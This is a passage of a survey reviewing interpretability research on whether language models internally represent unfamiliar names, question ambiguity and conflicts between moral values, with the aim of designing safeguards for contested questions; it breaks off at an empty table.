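Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, found a mechanism that fits these results. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever someone asks the model a question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because the features for Jordan suppress the default. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to the model, so nothing suppresses the default and the model apologises instead of naming a sport.

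When the researchers activated the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport. But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be strong to have an interesting effect. The features they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can also fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model had apparently recognised Karpathy's name and answered without having information about any of his papers.

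A question about values could trigger the same mistake. A model trained on news reports about Christopher Pelkey may well recognise his name. That recognition would push it towards answering whether he consented to the AI avatar his family made of him, although the reports do not settle this.

### Familiar names, unreliable answers

*HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, also finds that models do badly with half-familiar subjects. It includes questions about invented businesses and events in real places. Models were less likely to refuse, and more likely to hallucinate, when the place was moderately well known than when it was obscure or famous. The paper suggests that models have learned enough about famous places to detect the invention, and can detect that they have learned little about obscure ones.

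*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between recognition and knowledge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 names of each kind in each category. Before the models wrote anything, Brzezinka measured how widely the activity in each layer was spread over its neurons. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every model size. It separated famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so it was not just detecting odd-looking names.

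The models' answers were much less reliable. When the standard was five correct answers out of five, the smallest model met it for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for 19. A more lenient standard raised these figures to 6 and 33. Yet across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models refused twice and hedged once. Their internal representations contained information about familiarity, but the models almost never used it to hold back.

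Brzezinka extended the work to twelve models in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026). One of them, Gemma-4-12B, did refuse some questions without intervention. Shifting its activations towards unfamiliarity at a single layer raised refusals on well-known names from 24 to 100 per cent, and shifting them the other way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73 per cent to zero. So the link between recognition and refusal exists in a newer model too, but whether the familiarity signal affects a model's behaviour depends on how its developers trained it. A separate detector could read the signal even in a model whose behaviour it doesn't affect.

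In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two more recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognise 14 to 20 per cent of made-up names.

### What "I don't know" can mean

Ferrando and colleagues also searched the chat models for features that predict wrong answers. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, with refusals excluded. In ordinary text, this feature is active on sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

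That is a broader kind of doubt than failing to recognise a name, and asking what Pelkey would have wanted might trigger it. The case of the man who clicks "I agree" on terms he has not read is less likely to trigger it, because nobody in that story is withholding a fact and an investigation would not settle whether he consented.

A feature for "I don't know" can be active even when the model can answer correctly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar describes a preliminary experiment in which he told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and that this was a problem for grown-ups. Without that instruction, it gave the correct answer. Features for speaking as a child had increased the activity of the "I don't know" feature. A safeguard based on this feature alone would wrongly report a gap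 in knowledge when the model was playing a role. Chatbots often play characters, so the same problem could arise with a feature for moral doubt.

### A few neurons for ambiguous questions

A question can also be hard to answer because it is ambiguous, even when every name in it is familiar. The answer to "Who was the president in 1989?", for example, depends on the country. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent this kind of ambiguity before they answer.

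The researchers used two collections of questions, AmbigQA and SituatedQA. AmbigQA contains real search questions with several plausible readings, along with annotators' rewrites that each specify one reading. SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place. From each collection, they paired ambiguous questions with clear versions, such as "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" They averaged the activations over each question's tokens at layer 14 and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart, with 400 questions of each kind for training and 1,000 for testing.

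Next, the researchers looked for the neurons the probe relied on, where a neuron is one number in the list of activations. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, added random noise to the top ones, and recorded how far the probe's accuracy fell. One neuron stood out in each of two models, and three stood out in the third. The same neurons stood out on both collections. Finally, they trained new probes that could use only these neurons.

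| Model | Neurons kept | AmbigQA, all neurons | AmbigQA, kept neurons | SituatedQA, all neurons | SituatedQA, kept neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 91% | 89% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

These figures are accuracies, and guessing would get 50 per cent. Prompting the same models to say whether a question was ambiguous, or to ask for clarification if it was, gave accuracies between 47 and 60 per cent. The models appear to contain a clear sign of ambiguity that their answers don't reflect when prompted.

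### Did the rewriting give the answer away?

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, object that this comparison introduces systematic differences in wording, because every clear question is an ambiguous one rewritten with added words. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" A probe could do well by detecting added names, dates and places, whether or not the model represents the original question as having several answers.

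They also point to the layers involved. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy stopped rising before layer 5, and the single neuron in Gemma passed 90 per cent accuracy by layer 2. Early layers mostly represent individual words and phrases. Detecting that "the president in 1989" could refer to several people presumably requires a model to combine the words and use stored information about governments, which should take more layers.

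Another check by Zhang and colleagues gives the objection some support. They ran their small probes on 1,000 unmodified questions from TriviaQA. The probes classified between 89 and 98.5 per cent as clear, which the researchers took to mean few false alarms. But Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16 per cent of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. If that holds for this sample, the probe that flagged only 1.5 per cent missed at least nine in ten of the ambiguous questions.

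A fairer test compares ambiguous and unambiguous questions that are all worded as people originally asked them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues ran this test with AmbigQA and TriviaQA. They also used NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions, some of which have conflicting evidence. They trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 15, a middle layer, at the last token of the model's answer. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy and counted the distinct meanings. The AUROCs for predicting ambiguity were as follows.

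| Questions | Layer 15 | Semantic entropy | Number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| NCQA | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

We can't compare an AUROC directly with an accuracy, but 0.73 is clearly weaker than the near-perfect separation that Zhang and colleagues found. Still, the activations contained information about ambiguity in AmbigQA that was missing from the sampled answers. This partly answers a question that Tomov and colleagues left open when they showed that ambiguity and ignorance can produce identical answers. Topic may account for some of the 0.73, since questions about sport or television series may be ambiguous more often than questions about chemistry.

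The other two results are less encouraging. A language model supplied the ambiguity labels for TriviaQA, so labeling errors could have lowered the AUROC. NCQA has only 434 questions, which makes its figure less certain, and counting the meanings of the sampled answers did almost as well as reading the activations.

### A detector that rewrites the question

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, try to detect ambiguity without using the model's activations. They have a language model rewrite each question 20 times, expecting the rewrites of an ambiguous question to differ more in meaning. For example, one rewrite of "Who played Spiderman?" might be about the 2002 film and another about the 2012 film. A separate model converts each rewrite into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

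They scale each list to length 1 and reduce it to ten dimensions. If *V* is the matrix whose columns are these lists, their score is

log det(*V*ᵀ*V* + ε*I*),

where *I* is the identity matrix and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the determinant above zero. Without the constant or the reduction to ten dimensions, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the lists span. For two lists at an angle θ, it is 1 − cos²θ. At 10 degrees this is 0.03, with a logarithm of −3.5, and at 60 degrees it is 0.75, with a logarithm of −0.29. A higher score therefore means that the rewrites differ more.

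The method correctly classified 58.0 per cent of 3,000 questions in CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous requests, and 55.7 per cent of 5,000 questions from AmbigQA. Half the questions in each set were ambiguous, so guessing would get 50 per cent. The method had the highest accuracy on both sets in a comparison that included asking ChatGPT and GPT-4o whether the questions were ambiguous. All the models compared date from 2024 or earlier.

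Li and colleagues, like Staliūnaitė and colleagues, compared questions that people had labelled ambiguous or unambiguous, and both found AmbigQA much harder than Zhang and colleagues did. The methods differ, so these results don't prove that wording explains the gap, but they make that explanation more plausible.

Rewriting would probably do even worse at finding disputes about values. Twenty versions of the question about unread terms could all describe the same man, click and sale of data. The question in each would still be whether he "consented" or "agreed", so the versions would stay close together.

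### Changing the neurons

Zhang and colleagues partly answer the objection about wording by also testing what the neurons do. From each collection, they took 500 ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly and shifted the model's few selected neurons while it processed them. Llama then abstained on about half the questions, Mistral on 18 per cent in AmbigQA and 24 per cent in SituatedQA, and Gemma on 13 and 12 per cent. Shifting all the neurons raised abstention to between 54 and 93 per cent, depending on the model and collection. The reverse shift made the models answer some questions on which they had previously abstained.

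If the neurons responded only to an added word, and nothing later in the network depended on them, shifting them should not have had these effects. So they seem to influence whether a model answers, but it is less clear that they do so by representing ambiguity.

One reason for doubt is how the researchers chose the direction of the shift. They compared ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions it had answered, and they added text to the prompts to reinforce each style of response. The direction therefore reflects the difference between abstaining and answering as well as the difference between ambiguous and clear questions. A better comparison would use ambiguous and clear questions that the model had answered in the same way. If shifting along the resulting direction still made the model ask for clarification, the evidence that it represents ambiguity would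 be much stronger. Shifting randomly chosen neurons by the same amount would also help, as a control like the one Ferrando and colleagues used for their features.

The examples of changed answers are also mixed. After the shift, Mistral replied that the question of who has won the most men's world cups depends on the context, which is a sensible response to ambiguity. Gemma, asked to name the current prime minister of Iraq, replied that it had no access to real-time information. This reply claims missing knowledge rather than ambiguity, but GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, had instructions to count a refusal for lack of information as a success. Some of the neurons' effect may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, like the one that unfamiliar names trigger.

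The neurons could also be useful to the model even if they respond to wording. A question with no date or place often needs one, so a model might learn to be more cautious when either is missing. This would help with "Who was the president in 1989?", which names no country, but not with a question about a contested case that gives every relevant detail.

### Do ambiguity labels help to predict errors?

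A sign of ambiguity would be useful even without a theory of values if it helped to tell whether a model's answers vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of asking how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising) are acceptable answers. An error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 74 per cent chance that the model's answer was wrong. Adding an estimate of ambiguity reduced the predicted chance to almost zero.

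They tried two ways of using the estimate. One trains separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and weights them by the estimated probability of ambiguity. The other adds a multiple of that probability to the score used to decide which answers to reject. They measured the benefit with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a system rejects answers at random and 1 if it always rejects wrong answers before right ones.

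With Qwen3-14B and semantic entropy, the first method raised the ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. The gains were smaller when the predictor already had all six tested uncertainty measures: from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA.

Estimated ambiguity often helped more than the true labels. With the true labels, the ratio for semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose only to 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the ratio for one of the weaker uncertainty measures rose from 0.20 to 0.57 with the estimates and stayed at 0.20 with the labels. The estimates therefore seem to contain information about errors beyond ambiguity, so we can't credit the whole improvement to ambiguity.

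The results on NCQA have a different problem, because the true ambiguity labels nearly revealed which answers were right. The data accept both yes and no for ambiguous questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", where the collapse of Roman institutions supports yes and the achievements of the Islamic and Carolingian worlds support no. All five models tested therefore scored 100 per cent on the ambiguous questions, and with all six measures the true labels raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.97.

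This scoring may be reasonable for a history quiz, but it would be the wrong way to train a safeguard for values. If either verdict on the unread terms counted as correct, the safeguard would learn to treat contested cases as ones a model can answer without risk.

### A missing detail or an undecided concept

"Did she consent?" is hard to answer if we don't know who she is or what someone proposed to her. It is also hard to say whether the man who clicks "I agree" on unread terms has consented, even though we know what happened. A model should respond differently to these two questions, so a detector needs to distinguish them.

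One way to define the difference is to measure disagreement among informed people, using the same entropy formula as for sampled answers. Suppose ten people see only "Did she consent?", and five guess yes and five guess no. The entropy is 0.69. If we add that she is an adult patient who read the leaflet, asked two questions and signed the form, all ten say yes and the entropy falls to 0, so the missing context caused all of the disagreement. Now suppose the same people split evenly over whether the man consented to the unread terms, and still do after we tell them how long the terms were and how many seconds he spent on the page. The entropy that remains once people have the relevant facts and agree on the sense of the question comes from the concept.

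Many real cases involve both an unknown fact and an ambiguous question. Even if a letter from Pelkey showed what he wanted, people could still disagree about whether a wish expressed in advance counts as consent to words he never saw.

AmbigQA and SituatedQA consist mainly of questions with missing context, which become clear once a reading, time or place is specified. One of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with their probes defines ambiguity as missing context. It prompts the model to add any missing details to a question, and classifies the question as ambiguous if the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities then falls by more than 0.5. It was right on 54 to 62 per cent of questions. Even a perfect version would miss the unread terms, because no added detail would reduce the entropy.

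The question about the Dark Ages is closer to a dispute over a concept, because historians could agree on every date and document and still disagree about whether "dark" is a fair description. Staliūnaitė and colleagues' best classifier did poorly on questions like this, with an AUROC of 0.65 on NCQA, though the small number of questions limits what we can conclude.

A model may also be less likely to mark an undecided concept internally than a word with two meanings. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small language models on recipes and children's stories in which they had replaced pairs of words with single invented words. Some invented words stood for two unrelated things, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmelade", and others for two things of the same kind, such as "papango" for "mango" and "papaya". The models' representations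 of words like "structalade" separated into two meanings according to context, while those of words like "papango" stayed general.

Staying general is usually fine, because many sentences about a papango are equally true of both fruits. "Consent" may work the same way in ordinary cases, where the same person is affected, has the authority and signs. If a model carries the general idea into a case where these are different people, its activations may contain no sign that a choice is needed. But Regneri and colleagues used very small models and simple texts, so the result may not hold for large models, whose training probably separates the parts of consent.

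The usual response to an ambiguous question is to ask for clarification. For "Who was the president in 1989?", the model can ask which country the user means, and the user is the right person to answer. For the unread terms, it could ask whether the user means legal or moral consent. That would help if the user only wanted to know how courts treat such clicks. But if the model is acting for the company that wants to sell the data, asking which view of consent to apply lets the company decide a question when it benefits from one of the answers.

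## Do models represent conflicts between values?

A case can be hard even when every concept in it is clear. Suppose an adult patient refuses a blood transfusion, knowing that she will probably die without it. She has plainly not consented, and the transfusion would plainly help her. The case is hard because doctors can't both respect her refusal and protect her welfare.

If a model represents the two values separately, a detector could flag cases where they support different verdicts. It could also identify the values involved, which neither semantic entropy nor a feature for "I don't know" can do, so the model could ask a person a more useful question.

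### Probes for five ethical frameworks

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained separate probes for five ethical frameworks: deontology (based on duties and rules), utilitarianism (effects on well-being), virtue ethics (character), justice, and commonsense morality. The scenarios came from ETHICS, a benchmark of short, mostly everyday situations, each with a right answer. The researchers turned each scenario into a question with two possible answers, A and B, and never named a framework in the question. The probes were logistic regressions trained on the activations at the last token, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

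The probes worked well within a single ethical framework. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy reached about 95 per cent on virtue ethics and 84 per cent on utilitarianism.

The researchers then tested each probe on the other four frameworks, using a layer about 65 per cent of the way through the network, where transfer was best. They reasoned that if a model represented only a general distinction between good and bad, a probe for one framework should do about equally well on all the others. But the deontology probe for Llama 3.3 70B classified 67 per cent of the virtue questions correctly, while the commonsense probe got only 51 per cent of the justice questions right, which is close to chance.

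The probes stayed confident even when they failed. In some transfers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was over 40 percentage points. Overconfidence is unsurprising in linear probes, but it is a serious problem if disagreement between probes is used to detect conflicts between values. Two probes may make confident, opposing predictions about a scenario because one of them doesn't apply to it.

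Xu and colleagues argue that the uneven transfer rules out a single good-or-bad dimension. However, the five sets of questions also differ in form. For example, the utilitarian questions ask which of two scenarios is preferable, while the virtue questions ask whether a behaviour reflects a certain trait. A probe could fail on a new framework because the form of the question changed.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for separate moral directions. The study covered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For comparison, it used breaches of social convention written in the same format as the moral examples, so format alone could not explain a direction's success. On Reddit posts labelled by people, every concern was separable in every base model,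 though sometimes only slightly. This makes it plausible that a model has distinct representations to compare, but the study did not test what happens when two concerns conflict.

### Scoring a conflict

To look for conflicts, Xu and colleagues compared the deontology and utilitarianism probes at a later layer, about 90 per cent of the way through the network. Let *p_d* and *p_u* be the probabilities from the two probes. Each probe's confidence is *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|, which is 0 when the probability is one half and 1 when it is 0 or 1. The conflict score is then

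*C* = |*p_d* − *p_u*| × min(*c_d*, *c_u*).

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, they differ by 0.7 and the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the difference and both confidences are 0.1, so the score is 0.01. Multiplying by the lower confidence keeps the score low when either probe is unsure, because the researchers wanted to find real dilemmas rather than general uncertainty.

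The score can be higher when both probabilities favour the same answer than when they favour different answers. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 score 0.19 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11, while probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 score only 0.09. A detector could avoid this by ignoring scenarios where both probabilities are on the same side of 0.5.

The researchers expected a model with an internal conflict to be inconsistent. They took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and sampled ten answers to each at a setting that makes a model's choices more random. They measured the entropy of the choice between A and B, and report the correlation between conflict and entropy for three of the models.

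| Model | Scenarios | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

With correlations of this size, the conflict score accounts for about 8 to 13 per cent of the variation in entropy. That may be an overestimate, because leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to strengthen a correlation. For Mistral and Llama, only 62 of the 200 selected scenarios remained after the researchers filtered for usable choices.

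The conflict score would also have to improve on simpler signals. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the entropy of a model's repeated verdicts on a scenario predicted how often its verdict flipped when the scenario was altered, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for a DeepSeek model. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the conflict score, because the outcome is different, but they show that repeated answers alone can identify many unstable cases. The conflict score's main practical advantage is that it needs only one pass through the model.

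A low score may not be a reliable sign of safety either. Nearly half of the scenarios scored zero in Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers retrained the model's probes on resampled data, the new scores correlated at about 0.76 with one another, so the overall ranking was fairly stable. But on average, fewer than half of the scenarios in the quarter with the least conflict under one set of probes were also in that quarter under another.

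### Paraphrases, steering and difficulty

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks that weakened their interpretation. They reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning and found that the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly. The probes therefore depended partly on the benchmark's wording.

The researchers also steered the models by shifting their activations along the probes' directions. This changed how often a model preferred answer A to answer B, but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate.

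The labels may help explain this result. In the utilitarian questions, the pleasanter scenario came first or second at random, and the label recorded which. The probe therefore learned to predict a position, and activations so near the end of the network probably contain a good deal of information about the letter the model is about to write. A question about a duty has no pair of scenarios to compare, so it is hard to say what this probe's probability means for one. The two probes might disagree only because the model gives A and B similar probabilities, which would also raise the entropy of its choices without any conflict between duties and consequences.

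The third problem is that a complicated or unclear scenario could make the probes disagree and the answers vary. Xu and colleagues did not control for this difficulty. Unstable choices need not come from opposing values. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that in highly ambiguous scenarios, adding morally irrelevant material shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 per cent on average.

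Steering along moral directions worked better for Yu and colleagues, who added their directions to the models' activations and measured agreement with statements in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the score for that concern rose steadily with steering strength. So some moral directions do influence answers, even though the probe directions for duties and consequences apparently did not.

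Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, took a different approach to studying duties and consequences in three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They looked for layers where duty-based and consequence-based reasoning use the same attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, but different units immediately afterwards. When they blocked the path from the shared heads to the units for one kind of reasoning, the models' reasoning about everyday dilemmas shifted towards the other kind.

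This result is consistent with the model having both lines of reasoning available at once. However, the researchers chose the units by how closely they matched the model's output direction for a word such as "deontology", and their main measure was which framework the model named. The intervention might therefore change the label more than the reasoning, although they report that human evaluation supported the method. They also did not test whether both paths are more active when people disagree about a case.

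### Dilemmas that combine two moral concerns

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used dilemmas written for the study. The study draws on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgment to a few basic concerns. It uses six foundations, which are the five that Yu and colleagues used plus liberty.

Reblitz-Richardson first trained a probe for each foundation to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Claude then generated 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In a dilemma between care and authority, for example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each dilemma had a neutral counterpart, and Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each pair of foundations to distinguish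 the dilemmas from their counterparts.

In OLMo-2 1B, a small model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the 15 dilemma probes had an average accuracy of 94.2 per cent. This figure is less precise than it sounds, because each probe's accuracy comes from the best of 16 layers, and each test set came from only about four dilemmas.

Reblitz-Richardson then asked whether a direction for a dilemma is built from the directions for its two foundations. The measure is the share of the dilemma direction's squared length that lies in the plane defined by the two foundation directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the foundation directions are perpendicular, and the dilemma direction has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with one and 0.24 with the other, the share is 0.25² + 0.24², or about 0.12.

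The average share was 0.118. As a baseline, Reblitz-Richardson also measured each dilemma direction against planes defined by two foundations that were not in the dilemma. This gave 0.044, so the real pairs scored 2.7 times as high. Both figures use the most favourable layer for each dilemma. Averaged over all layers, they fall to 0.091 and 0.039, a ratio of 2.3. The results were similar in a 7-billion-parameter version and in a related model with a different architecture.

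The direction for "care against authority" is therefore related to care and authority in particular. Reblitz-Richardson goes further and concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself". One argument is that both foundations contribute almost equally to the part of the direction that lies in their plane, as if the model represented both claims without favouring either. The other is that about 88 per cent of the direction lies outside the plane, and this part could encode features of the conflict.

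But we would also expect roughly equal contributions from a probe that detects care and authority but no tension between them. "The nurse followed the protocol exactly and eased the patient's pain" involves both foundations without conflict. Another passage in the paper suggests that much of the remaining 88 per cent probably reflects style, because the examples for single foundations are plain statements, while the dilemmas read like small stories. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lay in the space of the six foundations, the dilemmas no longer formed a separate group.

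The dilemma probes only ever had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they could succeed by recognising moral content. Another result in the paper suggests that this would be enough. The single-foundation probes were not trained on any dilemmas, but dilemmas scored higher than their neutral counterparts along these probes' directions in more than 95 per cent of pairs. Ranking pairs is easier than classifying texts one at a time, so this result does not rule out that the dilemma probes learned something more, but their high accuracy is not evidence that they did.

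The paper includes a control with six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment. Directions for those concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations. The moral directions therefore share something that the non-moral ones do not, but it might be emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson did not test separately. More importantly for our question, the paper does not compare dilemmas with moral text that contains no dilemma.

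Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show how researchers could build one. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only one to three tokens, had five people rate them, and kept 227. Some pairs differ morally, and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The researchers showed each pair to 14 models with and without the word "morally".

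The attention heads that influenced moral verdicts accounted for about the same share of the effect on the other kinds of judgment. Many of the sparse features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". The models usually identified which standard was at stake, however. When they were asked what a phrase was a matter of, in 81 to 92 per cent of cases they gave the highest probability to the standard the raters had chosen.

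For dilemmas, the equivalent would be pairs such as "The nurse broke protocol to ease his pain" and "The nurse used protocol to ease his pain". Both mention the same rule and the same suffering, but following the rule conflicts with relieving the suffering only in the first. If a probe could tell the two sentences apart in many such pairs, on topics it had not trained on, we would have much better evidence that the model represents conflict.

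We would also want to see this in larger models. All three that Reblitz-Richardson studied come from one family, have at most about 7 billion parameters, and have had no training as assistants. That training could merge the representations of these values or separate them further. Xu and colleagues suggest it may have merged those of duties and consequences in Llama 3.3 70B, where many conflict scores were zero, but they did not compare the model with a version that lacked the training.

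### When one kind of good affects another

Two values can be compared only if the measure of one does not change with the other. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that many models confuse different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, while Qwen 2.5's had a correlation of 0.46 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.39 in the 72-billion-parameter model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the smaller model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77.

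In a second set of sentences, an object of known price appeared in the background, such as a watch on the nurse's wrist during the kidney donation. Models tended to rate the object as less valuable if the action was wrong. The commercial models in the study kept grammar separate from morality, but some still mixed morality into their price ratings. GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings correlated at 0.46 with the morality of the action. Grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings.

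The confusion also appeared in the activations, and it affected the models' answers. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations at a suitable layer, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55.

Suppose a company could make a large profit by selling data without its customers' consent. A conflict signal should show that the sale is good for the company's finances but bad by the standard of consent. If the financial measure falls along with the moral one, the gap between them shrinks and the signal may miss the conflict. At one middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, sentences' positions on the moral and economic directions had a correlation of −0.80, so a detector at that layer could instead report a conflict where there was none.

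Cho and colleagues did not test pairs of moral values, such as consent and welfare. If those pairs also overlap, a detector would need examples in which the two values vary independently, like the sentences about kidneys and watches.

### Is it a warning sign when a model mixes frameworks?

Researchers can also look for conflicts between values in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked models to reason about moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, a separate language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement between people.

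For GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, the leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time. Only about one answer in six kept the same leading theory throughout. The leading theory typically received about 35 points, so a small change in emphasis could count as a switch.

Mixing theories seems to be a normal part of a good answer. In an experiment with six OpenAI models, making them reason step by step from a single theory reduced their average accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. A safeguard that triggered whenever several theories were active would constantly stop the model, even when every theory supported the same verdict, such as that a doctor may break confidentiality to prevent a serious harm.

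Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the Llama and Qwen models to predict the mixture of theories from the activations at the end of each step. The probes' error was 22 per cent lower for Llama and 17 per cent lower for Qwen than that of a baseline that used only the step's position in the sequence. But the researchers recorded the activations after the model had written each step, so a probe could do well by picking up words such as "duty" and "benefit", which anyone could read in the text.

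Some evidence links frequent switching between theories to unstable verdicts. The researchers challenged 40 answers with three persuasive arguments each. Models changed their judgment in 88 per cent of the tests when their reasoning had switched and in 68 per cent when it had been consistent. The sample is small, and difficulty could again explain the pattern, since a hard scenario may both lead a model to try several approaches and make it easier to persuade.

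### Opposing values and unclear values

Even a perfect conflict signal would find only some of the cases that worry us. Suppose we had reliable probes for consent and welfare, each giving the probability that an act is acceptable by that value alone. The formula from Xu and colleagues could then give these scores for made-up probabilities.

| Act | Consent | Welfare | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
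| A nurse gives a flu jab to an adult who signed the form | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Doctors give blood to a patient who refused it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| A paramedic treats an unconscious crash victim | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| A website sells the data of a man who clicked "I agree" on terms he had not read | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

The signal would flag the transfusion case. It would also flag the paramedic's case, because the victim has not consented to treatment, although hardly anyone thinks the paramedic should wait. Values often conflict even when people agree about which one matters more.

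The unread terms score zero whatever the welfare probe outputs, because the consent probe is undecided and its confidence is 0. Xu and colleagues designed the formula to exclude this kind of uncertainty, which makes sense for finding dilemmas. But when the goal is to find stretched concepts, the formula misses cases where a value is unclear and nothing opposes it. If the consent probe were confident that such clicks count as consent, the score could be high only if the sale seemed harmful. The model might then weigh the man's welfare against his consent, which assumes that he consented.

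A defender of conflict signals could reply that doubt about a single value is often a conflict between the purposes it serves. People want rules about consent to protect them from deals they do not understand, but also to let them make binding agreements quickly. The dispute over unread terms arises because these two purposes conflict. Fuller made a similar point about the purpose of the rule on vehicles.

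This reply suggests a better design, which is to train probes for competing interpretations of the same value. One probe could detect whether the man performed an act of agreement, and another whether he understood what he was agreeing to. If the probes gave probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, the conflict score would be 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the alarm would identify the actual dispute. This design would resemble Armstrong's proposal to compare several candidate rewards that all fit the training examples.

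The probes would need training examples that separate the two readings. In ordinary cases, such as patients who read a form and sign it, agreement and understanding occur together, so both probes would learn the same thing. The dispute over unread terms is familiar enough that we can write examples of agreement without understanding. But when a new technology separates parts of a concept that have always occurred together, we may not know which probes to train.

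## Do the signals find contested values or only unfamiliar text?

A safeguard needs a signal that responds to the dispute in contested cases, but a signal may be higher on these cases only because it responds to the unusual wording, topics and formats that often come with a dispute.

### What each hypothesis predicts

We can call these the contested-value hypothesis and the unfamiliarity hypothesis. They make different predictions for the four example prompts about consent.

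| Prompt | Text | Value | If the signal tracks disputes | If it tracks unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
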